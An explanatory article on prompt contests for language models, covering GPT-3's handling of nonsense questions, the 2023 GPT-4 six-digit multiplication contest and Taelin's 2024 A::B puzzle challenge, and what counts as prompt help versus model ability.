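# What counts as cheating in prompt contests for language models: pasted rules, hints, scaffolds and token budgets

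## What a prompt contest tests, and the kinds of help a prompt can carry

A prompt contest is an open challenge, bounty, bet or leaderboard in which people try to make a language model succeed at a task without changing the model itself. They can change the input text and, under some rules, the software around the model. These contests usually start when someone says a model cannot do a task, someone else replies that it can if prompted properly, and a public test seems like the way to settle it. But a prompt can contain much of the answer, and between 2023 and 2026 contest organisers set very different limits on that help.

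A language model is a program that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability of each possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities. They come from training on a huge amount of text, and nobody may change them in a prompt contest. The prompt is the text a person supplies for the model to continue.

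### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker quizzed GPT-3, then OpenAI's new model. He used the prompt OpenAI suggested, which placed five ordinary questions and their answers, such as who won the World Series in 1995, before his own question. Solved questions like these, which the model can imitate, are called worked examples. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes. When asked nonsense questions, it answered that a blade of grass has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but had no good way to object to a question. He added that his prompt contained no nonsense examples and that other people's prompts did better.

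One of those people was Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (Sabeti, 2020) reproduces his reply that everything depends on the prelude. Cammarata introduced the quiz as a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and he added two nonsense questions as examples. GPT-3 then answered "yo be real" when asked how many bonks are in a quoit.

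Cammarata's prompt may have uncovered an ability that GPT-3 already had, or it may have supplied that ability. Getting a model to show what it can already do is usually called elicitation. Teaching in the prompt means supplying knowledge or a method that the model would not otherwise have used.

Arram Sabeti's follow-up gives some evidence for each. He wrote a longer prompt with thirteen worked examples, five of them nonsense, and tried it on new questions. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It flagged a question about how many kidneys a pencil has, but answered "two" when asked about a cow. Nothing in the prompt mentions kidneys, so that distinction must have come from training.

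Other results look more like the prompt teaching GPT-3 the wrong lesson. GPT-3 at first flagged "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "How" was nonsense. He added two sensible "How" questions, which fixed the error, and he counted the item as a success in his 29. GPT-3 also flagged sensible questions that closely resembled the nonsense examples. One example had asked about jumping from Hawaii on rainbows, and GPT-3 then flagged "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" Evidently, it had partly learned from the prompt to associate certain words with nonsense.

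Two of Sabeti's examples also repeat Lacker's test questions almost word for word, so correct answers to Lacker's list would not have shown much with that prompt. The standard protection is a held-out test, which uses instances that the prompt's author could not see while writing it. Sabeti's new questions partly served as one until he fixed the prompt midway through.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

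The writer Gwern Branwen drew a general rule from cases like this. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, preserves his tweet from that July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means drawing answers from the model. One prompt that produces right answers well above chance shows that some prompt works, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad. Branwen reported that better wording or settings had fixed most of his own failures with GPT-3.

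This happens because the model continues a document, and a document that opens with five straight answers to five straight questions most plausibly continues with a sixth straight answer. Even with Cammarata's version, Sabeti found that "yo" had a probability of only about 36% on the question about bonks, while the first word of a serious answer had 17.5%.

The result also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so a prompt that leads to a wrong answer does so every time. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a LessWrong thread, pointed out that drawing several varied answers and ranking them might almost always give the right one.

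Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but it still changes their results a lot. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured accuracy on false claims as the questions were worded to assume more and more strongly that the claims were true. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 72.7% to 15.5%. With medium reasoning, it still fell from 78.8% to 29.6%.

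A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is detectable inside it. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, on 25 facts. When the prompt slipped in a falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with the falsehood on 18 of them. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it on between one and four. They then erased the component of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the false word. This restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases in which it had been detectable inside the model but missing from the output, while erasing a random component restored it in none.

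Taken strictly, Branwen's rule makes it impossible to prove that a model can't do a task, since there is always another prompt to try. But if many people enter a contest with money or pride at stake and none finds a working prompt, their failure is some evidence that the model can't do it. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked.

### When the prompt does the work

The opposite worry is that "some prompt works" is too weak a standard. A prompt that contains the answer would meet it, because the model could copy the answer out, but nobody would call that an ability. Cases where the prompt gives much less help are harder to judge. The nonsense questions are a good example because Cammarata added only a few sentences of introduction and two examples.

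The argument came back in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an article in *The Economist* about GPT-3's solemn replies to absurd questions. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a LessWrong post, answered him with a version of the "yo be real" line. A commenter there replied that announcing nonsense in advance makes the task much easier. In ordinary text perhaps one question in 10,000 is nonsense, so a reader needs very strong evidence before calling a particular question absurd. Once the prompt warns that some questions are nonsense, the starting expectation might be one in three. Suppose the model should object once it reaches 80% confidence. By Bayes' rule, the evidence in the question must then shift the odds by a factor of about 40,000 without the warning and 8 with it. Simple tricks, such as noticing words that rarely occur together, could plausibly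 provide enough evidence for the factor of 8. Both starting figures are the commenter's guesses, but the gap stays large under any reasonable ones.

Davis (2022) tested whether GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from odd ones rather than sense from nonsense. He gave the model a third possible reply, "I don't know", and asked it unusual but meaningful questions. When asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings hang within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 gave the reply meant for nonsense, "yo be real". From a very small sample, Davis judged that it told the categories apart better than chance, but certainly not reliably.

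Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found the same weakness in a more controlled test of small models on real questions from Reddit users. When instructed to check the premises, a model also challenged 57% of the sound questions. The instruction made the model object more often without making it much better at distinguishing sound questions from those with faulty premises. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state could partly distinguish them, and when Wagner used it to choose where the instruction applied, the share of justified challenges tripled. The model therefore held some usable information that the instruction alone did not bring out. This finding supports Branwen's side, though the overall result mostly supports his critics.

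Models can object to broken premises without objecting to everything. *RPCBench* (2026) gave eleven models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, where the two requests in each pair differed only in that one had a broken premise. The models caught the broken premise 49.45% of the time and wrongly criticised the sound version 0.55% of the time. A contest over nonsense questions also needs sound versions of those questions, because otherwise an entrant can win with a prompt that makes the model object to everything.

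Cammarata's prompt therefore helped GPT-3 by giving it the option of objecting and implying that objections would be needed, but GPT-3 supplied much of the judgement itself. Sabeti's longer version also accidentally included a few misleading cues.

### Three things a contest may be asking

Lacker and Cammarata were both right, because they were answering different questions. Lacker had asked what the model does by default. For that question, "unaided" means that nobody added anything to what an ordinary user would type. This standard was hard to apply to GPT-3, which had not been trained to answer questions. Lacker had to show it five examples to get a quiz going at all, and those examples nudged it towards answering everything. Later chatbots can take a bare question, and their makers can train how they respond by default. Commenters on the 2022 post noted that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's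 examples with no special line in the prompt. The default still varies widely between models. When Arena, a site that compares models, put 100 nonsense questions to more than 80 of them in 2026, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%.

Cammarata asked what the model can do with the best general prompt. In this version, the author may write pages of advice, as long as the text is the same for every instance and the author writes it before seeing the test. "Unaided" here means without help on the particular instance. This is the version that needs a held-out test. A repair like Sabeti's, made after the model fails a test question, breaks the rule that the prompt must be written first.

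A contest can also test what a model and a helper can do together. The helper may be a person who reads each attempt and suggests a correction, or a scaffold (also called a harness), which is a program that feeds the model prompts, keeps its notes, gives it tools and passes on its answers. The label "unaided" makes little sense when the contest tests both together. It is more useful to compare their joint result with what the helper can do alone, because if a short program solves the puzzle without any model, their joint success is no evidence about the model.

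### The kinds of help

Suppose the task is the old puzzle of measuring out exactly 4 litres with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. An entrant could add any of these lines to the prompt.

| Kind of help | An invented line of prompt |
|---|---|
| Task rules: which moves are legal and what counts as a correct answer | "You may fill a jug, empty a jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full." |
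| Solution procedure: a method that solves any instance if followed step by step | "Keep filling the smaller jug and pouring it into the larger. Empty the larger whenever it is full. Stop when a jug holds the target." |
| Worked example: a solved instance to imitate | "Jugs of 4 and 3 litres, target 2: fill the 3, pour it into the 4, fill the 3 again, top up the 4. The 3 now holds 2." |
| Instance hint: help with one particular problem or position | "For this one, start by filling the 5-litre jug." |
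| Tools: other programs the model can use | "You may write Python code, and its output will appear below." |
| Selection among many tries | "Write 50 separate solutions. A checking program will keep one that works." |
| Larger token budget: more text to read or write while working | "Use up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning before you answer." |

These kinds of help overlap. "Never return to a position you have already had" reads like a rule, but the puzzle has no such rule, and the line narrows the search as a procedure would. A worked example can also supply a procedure if it shows the steps. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert recounts that examples with intermediate steps sharply raised early models' math scores, and that people soon got roughly the same effect by adding only "Let's think step by step". That line contains no method, which suggests that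 much of the gain from the longer examples came from elicitation.

Selection and token budgets can change a result as much as knowledge about the puzzle can, though they add none. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has about a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. Pass@k doesn't specify who picks out the successful try. A trivial checking program can do this for the jugs, but for a long proof the picking may take most of the effort. On budgets, Lambert reports that rerunning Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, with three to five times as much time raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 6 to 15 points.

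A scaffold can provide every kind of help in the table at once, often without anyone listing what it provides. Lambert therefore treats a score as a property of the whole system, including the software that runs the model. Three bugs in that software kept Kimi K2 below 20% success at calling tools. After engineers fixed them, the same weights reached 99.9%.

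## The 2023 multiplication contest: pasting in the method and counting its length

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a user of the forum LessWrong started the *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, which asked for the shortest prompt that would get the model to multiply six-digit integers with over 75% accuracy. The prompt could contain anything, so entrants could paste in a complete method, but its length counted.

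GPT-4 already seemed to have the skills it needed to multiply large numbers. It could multiply two-digit numbers consistently, write code for multiplying large ones, and explain Karatsuba multiplication, a well-known shortcut. Karatsuba's method splits the digits of each number in half, so two six-digit numbers become 1000a + b and 1000c + d. Their product is 1,000,000ac + 1000(ad + bc) + bd. Computing this directly takes four smaller products, but Karatsuba's method needs only three, because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. GPT-4 didn't combine these skills when asked to multiply six-digit numbers, and the organiser wanted to know how little prompting it would need to do so.

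One commenter compared the exercise to eating soup with a fork, because training a model to predict text wouldn't lead it to develop a multiplication algorithm. The organiser replied that people have no built-in algorithm either, but can multiply with a scratchpad. Multiplication was interesting because it was perhaps the simplest thing GPT-4 couldn't do consistently.

### The entries

The organiser's own prompt worked through 191241 × 741122 in two-digit blocks, then told GPT-4 to multiply 183112 by 994531 in exactly the same way. The method is ordinary long multiplication with blocks in place of single digits, despite the talk of Karatsuba. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 182,110,560,472. The organiser posted only that answer, so the last column below reconstructs the working the method requires.

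| Step | Supplied by the prompt | Left to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Split both numbers into blocks | 19, 12, 41 and 74, 11, 22 | 18, 31, 12 and 99, 45, 31 |
| Multiply the leading blocks | 19 × 74 = 1406 | 18 × 99 = 1782 |
| Add the two products one place down | 209 + 888 = 1097 | 810 + 3069 = 3879 |
| Add the three products in the middle place | 418 + 132 + 3034 = 3584 | 558 + 1395 + 1188 = 3141 |
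| Add the next two products | 264 + 451 = 715 | 961 + 540 = 1501 |
| Multiply the final blocks | 41 × 22 = 902 | 12 × 31 = 372 |
| Append two zeros and add the next total, four times | 1406 → 141,697 → 14,173,284 → 1,417,329,115 → 141,732,912,402 | 1782 → 182,079 → 18,211,041 → 1,821,105,601 → 182,110,560,472 |

The prompt specified every calculation and its order. GPT-4 had to fit new numbers into the pattern and then do nine small multiplications and eight additions. If errors are independent, a model still needs to get each of these 17 operations right about 98.3% of the time to reach 75% accuracy overall.

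Another entrant could never get this prompt to work in Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which also ran on GPT-4, but wrote a version about half as long that worked there most of the time. The shorter version dropped the algebra and wrote 191241 as 19e4 + 12e2 + 41, where "e4" stands for four zeros, so that each block showed its place value. It kept the whole method, including the same nine products, and the tidier notation probably made the multiplication easier for GPT-4.

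In a third prompt, which contained no worked example, the entrant asked GPT-4 to estimate the size of the product, multiply the numbers rounded to the nearest thousand, and find the last three digits. GPT-4 was then to depict a maths PhD student explaining Karatsuba's algorithm on 152469 × 793432 and a professor checking the steps with a calculator. GPT-4 had no calculator and only wrote approving remarks for the professor, but its answer, 120,973,783,608, was correct. The entrant then guessed that the part about the student would be enough, but a prompt with only that part failed.

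The seemingly unnecessary lines that the entrant cut had led GPT-4 to calculate two of the three products that Karatsuba's method needs here. It calculated 152 × 793 when rounding to thousands and 469 × 432 when finding the last three digits. That left only 621 × 1,225 for the "student" to calculate. This may be why the longer prompt succeeded, but each prompt was run only once, so it could also be luck.

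The contest's reported results are too few to rule out luck. The organiser's prompt and the student-and-professor prompt each had one reported success, and the half-length version's author said only that it worked "most of the time". Even a prompt that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single trial. To show at the usual 5% level that a prompt succeeds more than 75% of the time, an entrant would need 11 successes in a row, since 0.75¹¹ is about 4%. No entrant reported such a run, so the thread has promising prompts but no established winner.

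### A much longer prompt that did less

In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, posted on a statistics blog that August, Bob Carpenter tried teaching GPT-4 the way one might teach a person. His prompt began with all 100 products of one-digit numbers, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9. It then explained how to handle trailing zeros and worked through larger examples, breaking each number into hundreds, tens and ones.

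GPT-4 correctly multiplied 423 by 567 this way, and then 2357 by 15. With two four-digit numbers, it still broke the problem down properly and found the intermediate products, but it couldn't add up the 16 terms. Carpenter had meant to put "but not 4-digit multiplication" in his title, but took it out when he realised he had shown only that his own prompt failed. Branwen had urged the same caution with GPT-3.

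The April prompts suggest he was right to. Splitting the numbers into two-digit blocks reduces a four-digit multiplication from 16 products to four. Carpenter had pasted in a hundred facts that GPT-4 had almost certainly already learned, but the hard part was the long addition, which GPT-4 still had to do. A reader of the blog tried having ChatGPT write its own algorithm and revise it whenever the calculation service Wolfram|Alpha showed a mistake. This gave the right answer more than half the time, but not reliably.

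### When the prompt is a program

A prompt that specifies every step is close to being a computer program that the model runs. Jojic, Wang and Jojic explored this idea extensively in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine* (March 2023). Most of their experiments used code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI had tuned on code.

The main example was bubble sort, a procedure that runs along a list, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass makes no swaps. The prompt traced the sorting of 2, 3, 1, 5 in full. After every comparison it restated the list, the number of swaps so far, and a flag recording whether another pass was needed. It also gave the reason for each action before the action itself, so that the model could use the reason.

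The test was to count the swaps needed for 100 random lists of five digits, each longer than the list in the example. One version of the prompt got 74% right. Another, which also tracked the current position in the list, got 100%. The same approach worked on other tasks:

| Task | Program-like prompt | Best ordinary prompting | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the swaps in a bubble sort | 100% | 27% | 23% |
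| Find the longest stretch of letters with no repeats | 100% | 60% | 59% |
| Check whether brackets balance | 96% | 56% | 50% |
| Put five objects in order from clues | 76% | 32% | 20% |

The procedure for the ordering puzzles had a bug that could send it into an endless loop. On another task, finding the length of the longest sequence of symbols common to two short strings, the older model reached 93%. GPT-4 reached 49% when asked only to run the standard algorithm, and 69% when also asked to show the intermediate steps. The older model had a little help from a program that deleted old working, so that it saw only the prompt and the latest state.

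Jojic and colleagues concluded that some supposedly hard tests might measure prompt engineers' skill more than models' ability. The same argument applies to prompt contests in general, because a detailed enough prompt could in principle make a model succeed at any task with a known procedure, if the model follows simple steps reliably and has enough room to write. Success would then show that the model met those two conditions, but little about the task itself.

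Reliability is still a constraint. When the text contained many true statements such as "2<5 is true", the model tended to continue the pattern regardless of the numbers. After more than seven, it usually preferred "true" for 2<1 as well. Carpenter's 16-term sum went wrong during a similarly long run of simple steps.

In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) tested whether a detailed prompt for addition only reminds the model of an algorithm it learned in training. The correct prompt had three worked examples with answers of up to five digits, and with it code-davinci-002 added numbers almost perfectly with answers of up to 19 digits. They then put mistakes into the prompt. Accuracy fell only slightly when a minority of the worked steps contained an error, but dropped to nearly zero when every step did. The model was evidently following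 the method in the prompt, since a model relying on its own knowledge of addition should have ignored the bad instructions.

In April 2023, Thomas Miconi invented an operation so that models could not already know it. Starting from the left, the model multiplies the matching digits of two numbers and writes down the last digit of each result. If the tens digit of a result is odd, a carry flips between 0 and 1. Missing digits count as zero, and if the carry is 1 at the end, the model appends a 1. His prompt ends by asking the model to combine 17203 with 891457, which should give 8320501.

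Miconi reported that text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, learned the operation from four worked examples and applied it to longer numbers, though he gave no accuracy figure. Two of his four examples contain errors (one has 1 × 3 = 4), which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that occasional errors do little harm. The prompt contained the whole method. The model contributed one-digit multiplication and the substantial ability to follow a new procedure, but nobody would say it had known the operation all along.

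### Does a shorter prompt mean less help?

The LessWrong contest dealt with all this by counting prompt length. The A::B challenge of 2024, a contest over a symbol puzzle, also limited length, capping prompts at 8,000 tokens. Counting length is sound because there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and no prompt could list the answers to three quarters of them. A short prompt that passes must therefore leave some of the work to the model. But a procedure that covers every pair fits on half a page, so a length limit can rule out a table of answers but can't separate prompts that elicit an ability from prompts that teach one.

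Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a formal version of "shortest prompt wins". They define the complexity of a task T at target score δ, given a model's weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) such that program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ.

In the 2023 contest, δ was 75% and θ was GPT-4. A program can include a prompt, fine-tuning data or a small set of extra weights. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so any working program gives only an upper bound on the shortest length. The organiser described the long worked example in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. With an empty prompt, no model in the study had passed 29.6%.

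Their way of counting also handles prompts like Carpenter's. They compress each prompt using the model itself, so text the model could have predicted adds almost nothing to the counted length. A hundred lines of times tables would add very little, because any competent model can fill them in.

Compression doesn't remove the other loophole, which is to name a known algorithm. "Use Karatsuba's method" is short by any measure. One defence of the low score is that the name works only if the model has already learned the method, and no name would have helped with Miconi's operation. This defence seems right for multiplication. GPT-4 had already learned several suitable methods, so picking one for it gave it little help, and the short Karatsuba prompt failed in the one reported trial.

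The defence is weaker when the hard part is finding the right approach. Naming one method out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, even if it would take weeks to discover which one works. In some games, one sentence is enough to state a strategy that always wins.

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, makes the same complaint about token counts and proposes measuring how much thinking a prompt saves the model. In simplified form, the thinking needed for an answer is the number of thinking tokens per attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success with 20,000 tokens of thinking and no hint, and an 80% chance with 2,000 tokens and the hint. It then needs 40,000 tokens without the hint and 2,500 with it. The hint reduces the thinking needed by a factor of 16, or 2⁴, so it is worth 4 bits. The full definition uses the best stopping point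 in each run and takes the median over many runs, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.

Pass tried this on twelve GSM8K problems, running a small reasoning model 64 times per problem with and without the first step of a correct solution. The step clearly helped on six problems and had a mixed, negligible or harmful effect on the other six. Evidently a correct hint can fail to help a particular model, as Carpenter's table probably failed to help GPT-4.

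This measure is closer than length to what people mean by help, and it would catch the one-sentence strategy. But it is a lot of work for a casual contest, because someone has to run the model many times without the prompt. The result also depends on the model. The two-digit-block method presumably helped GPT-4 a good deal in 2023, but it would help much less with a model that breaks up large numbers unasked.

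### Multiplication without a supplied method

Some newer models can multiply large numbers without being given a method. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal check in which models compute seven fixed products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right with no method supplied. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. The seven products had been public for a year, so this wasn't a held-out test.

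In May 2025, by contrast, only 12 of 50 models had solved the six-digit product, according to *are llms any good at mental math*, an earlier write-up of the same check. None got credit for the nine-digit product, but the scoring program had rounded the expected answer and could have marked a correct reply wrong. Some of the 2025 models were already choosing their own shortcuts unprompted, as the organiser had wanted GPT-4 to do. For 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, OpenAI's o3-mini-high split the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234, then replaced 89 with 90 − 1.

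Weaker models still benefit from a pasted method. In a demonstration in *Large Language Models* (2026), a model was given three problems that each multiplied a three-digit number by a two-digit number. Without the method, it got one right, and it answered 26,911 for 299 × 89 instead of 26,611. With the steps and a worked example in the prompt, it got all three right.

Generic encouragement does much less. *Emotion Prompts Don’t Help. Reasoning Does* compared ten additions to a multiplication question across 40 models, including flattery, threats and a promised $500. Only "Think step by step" raised the average. The gain was 3.5 percentage points overall and 17 to 20 points on products of four to seven digits.

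How much a model can write before answering now matters far more than how the prompt is worded. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its maximum reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimum. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any reasoning, but that even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones this way. Small models struggle with shorter numbers. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave five of them 16,991 products of up to three by four digits, with room for only ten tokens of output, and overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. When Qwen3.5-2B, one of the five, was wrong, it missed by an average of only 1.1%, so it usually got the size of the answer right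 but some digits wrong.

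## The A::B challenge of 2024: any prompt allowed, with limits on its size

In April 2024, a year after the multiplication contest, the programmer Victor Taelin posted "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". By GPTs he meant every language model that uses the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all chatbots. *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a prediction market page about the puzzle, preserves his tweet. Taelin wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, while every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that GPTs can't reason at all outside their training data and will never develop new science. He then offered $10,000 to anyone whose prompt proved him wrong.

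The multiplication contest had rewarded the shortest prompt. Taelin instead allowed any prompt of up to 8,000 tokens.

### The puzzle

Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, defined four tokens: A#, #A, B# and #B. They aren't the tokens that a language model reads, so it is clearer to call them symbols. The # shows which way a symbol faces, so A# faces right and #A faces left. Whenever two neighbours face each other, the solver must rewrite them:

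| Neighbours | What they become |
|---|---|
| A# #A | nothing |
| B# #B | nothing |
| A# #B | #B A# |
| B# #A | #A B# |

Matching letters vanish and different letters swap places. The solver stops when no two neighbours face each other. The instance in Taelin's tweet had seven symbols, and it takes seven steps:

| Step | Move | String after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A# B# B# #A B# #A #B |
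| 1 | The first B# #A swaps | A# B# #A B# B# #A #B |
| 2 | The first B# #A swaps | A# #A B# B# B# #A #B |
| 3 | A# #A vanishes | B# B# B# #A #B |
| 4 | B# #A swaps | B# B# #A B# #B |
| 5 | B# #B vanishes | B# B# #A |
| 6 | B# #A swaps | B# #A B# |
| 7 | B# #A swaps | #A B# B# |

The order of the moves doesn't matter, because each symbol faces only one neighbour. It can't belong to two facing pairs at once, so rewriting one pair leaves the others unchanged. In the jug puzzle, the solver has to work out which legal move to make. Any legal move in A::B is a good one, so the task rules already amount to a solution procedure, and the difficulty is in keeping track of the string.

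The problem also has a shortcut, because A# and #A behave like an opening and a closing bracket, as do B# and #B, and the two kinds are matched independently. A solver can cross out every matched pair, then write down the remaining left-facing symbols in their original order, followed by the remaining right-facing ones. In Taelin's instance, the only A# cancels the first #A, and the last B# cancels the #B, which leaves #A, B# and B# without any swapping. The contest prompts described below all have the model carry out the rewriting instead of using this shortcut.

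### The contest rules

Taelin set out the terms of the $10,000 offer in *A::B Prompting Challenge*. The entrant's text was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first, and the model then received only the puzzle. The entrant therefore also had to explain the rules of A::B.

| Contest rule | Help it let in | Help it shut out |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt may contain anything, up to 8,000 tokens | Task rules, a full solution procedure, worked examples, code as text, bribes and threats | A list of all the answers |
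| The puzzles are random strings of 12 symbols, unseen until the deadline | General advice | Instance hints |
| The answer may run to 32,000 tokens | Step-by-step working, scratchpads, self-checks | Unlimited working |
| The model gets one call | A review within the same answer | A scaffold that splits up the job, reports errors or picks the best of several tries |
| The model must write out the solution itself, without running code or using the internet | Code for the model to read | Tools |
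| Any public transformer model released by then, with no training on the puzzle | A choice among models | Changes to the weights |
| Entrants post a hash of the prompt before the deadline | Private revision up to that point | Copying, and changes after seeing the test |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one character gives a different fingerprint, so an entrant could keep a prompt hidden from rivals and later prove that it had existed before the deadline. Taelin promised to release the testing program only after the deadline. These two rules gave the contest a proper held-out test, which the multiplication contest had not guaranteed.

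The prize went to the first prompt to solve 45 of 50 puzzles. This was a fairly strict test. A prompt that solves 80% of puzzles on average would pass about 5% of the time, and one that solves 90% would pass about 62% of the time. But people could enter as often as they liked, which weakened the test. If someone entered twenty independent prompts, each with a true rate of 80%, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 63%.

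### Could a prompt just list the answers?

Taelin chose 12 symbols partly so that entrants couldn't fit every solution in the prompt. Each symbol can be one of four, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 puzzles with seven symbols, and he remarked that an entrant "could even fit all solutions in a prompt" at that length. With 12 symbols there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 puzzles, far too many to fit.

The second half of this argument is right. Even if each answer took a single token, a prompt of 8,000 tokens could cover only about one 12-symbol puzzle in 2,100. But the first half doesn't hold under his own rules. At one token per answer, 8,000 tokens would cover fewer than half of the seven-symbol puzzles, and real answers are longer. The answer to a seven-symbol puzzle averages about 4.3 symbols, so a bare list of the answers in a fixed order would contain some 70,000 symbols and need a much bigger prompt than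 the contest allowed.

The 8,000-token limit ruled out a table of answers for strings of seven symbols. An entrant could still have listed the results for shorter pieces, since there are only 256 strings of four symbols, but the model would then have had to combine those results, which is the original puzzle.

Going from seven symbols to 12 made each puzzle longer to work through. Taelin's page lists three inconsistent figures for the number of steps: a range of 0 to 24, a maximum of 36 and an average of 6. The true maximum is 36. Every move removes at least one pair in which a right-facing symbol stands somewhere to the left of a left-facing one, and a finished string has no such pairs. Twelve symbols can form at most 6 × 6 = 36 of these pairs, and six A# followed by six #B takes 36 swaps. The average over all 12-symbol puzzles is about 6.3, so Taelin's figure of 6 is also right.

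| Symbols in the puzzle | Possible puzzles | Average steps | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16,384 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 6.3 | 36 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 12.9 | 100 |

The 0-to-24 range probably describes the puzzles the testing program selected. Comments under the rules mention a test with one puzzle for "each difficulty level", and in one entrant's run, puzzle 5 had difficulty 10. If the program spread its puzzles evenly over that range, a typical one needed 11 or 12 steps, nearly twice as many as a typical random string. Assuming errors are independent, a model must get about 99.1% of its steps right to solve 90% of such puzzles.

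### The winners

State-of-the-art models at first solved about 10% of the puzzles, according to *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, a newsletter item from that week. Within 48 hours, entrants had passed 90%. An anonymous user named Bob, who posted on X as futuristfrog, won the $10,000 prize.

Taelin also offered $2,500 for the cheapest working prompt, which had to solve only 10 of 12 puzzles. A prompt with a true success rate of 70% would pass that test about a quarter of the time. A user called choltha won the prize, but said the prompt was essentially the work of another entrant, aniemerg. It ran on Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, and running the 12 puzzles cost $2.76.

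According to the bill for that run, the model read 108,128 tokens over 12 calls, or about 9,000 per call, of which the puzzle itself took up only a few dozen. By Anthropic's count, the winning prompt was therefore over the 8,000-token limit. Taelin's rules didn't specify a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Companies use different tokenizers, so the same prompt may have been within the limit by another company's count. A contest that limits size in tokens needs to name the tokenizer.

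The answers in that run averaged only about 1,300 tokens, so the limit of 32,000 was generous. In practice, many entrants had a tighter one, because the models they used stopped after 4,096 tokens. Another contender, IronChariot, got 8 of 12, with one wrong answer and three that ran out of room. The failures for length came at puzzles 8, 10 and 11, towards the hard end. A bare list of the strings would have fitted easily, since even 36 steps of 12 symbols come to perhaps 1,000 tokens, but prompts that demanded a comment on every pair used up the space. (Answer limits matter more with the planning puzzles.)

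The cheapest-prompt prize also led to an argument about timing. A user called ismellpillows reported 11 of 12 correct with GPT-4 for $1.85, well below the winning cost. choltha replied that this run came after the deadline. ismellpillows pointed out that the hash had been posted days earlier and that the rule covered prompts "submitted by Wednesday", but didn't press for the money. Under the quoted wording, the cheaper prompt seems to have had the better claim, because a hash commits the entrant to a prompt and running the test later gives no advantage.

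A cost limit is an interesting alternative to a size limit because cost includes both the help in the prompt and the model's own work. In choltha's run, reading the prompt cost $1.62 and writing the answers cost $1.14. But cost also depends on each company's prices, which are unrelated to how much help a prompt gives. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a cheaper model from Google, solved a puzzle with a slightly modified version of aniemerg's prompt, but too late to count.

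### What the prompts contained

The prompt behind the second prize first tells the model not to chat, but to observe the pattern and solve the problem. It lists all 16 possible pairs of neighbours and what happens to each, including the 12 that don't change. Ten worked examples follow, each with 12 symbols. The model numbers the symbols and goes through the string pair by pair, noting which pairs vanish, swap or stay, and which symbols to copy into the next line. A symbol keeps its number from one line to the next. One pass can handle several facing pairs, which partly explains the short answers. After the examples, the prompt repeats the instructions and the list of pairs.

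Nearly all of this is bookkeeping that gives the model a reliable way to avoid losing or duplicating a symbol. The prompt contains no insight into the puzzle beyond Taelin's four rules.

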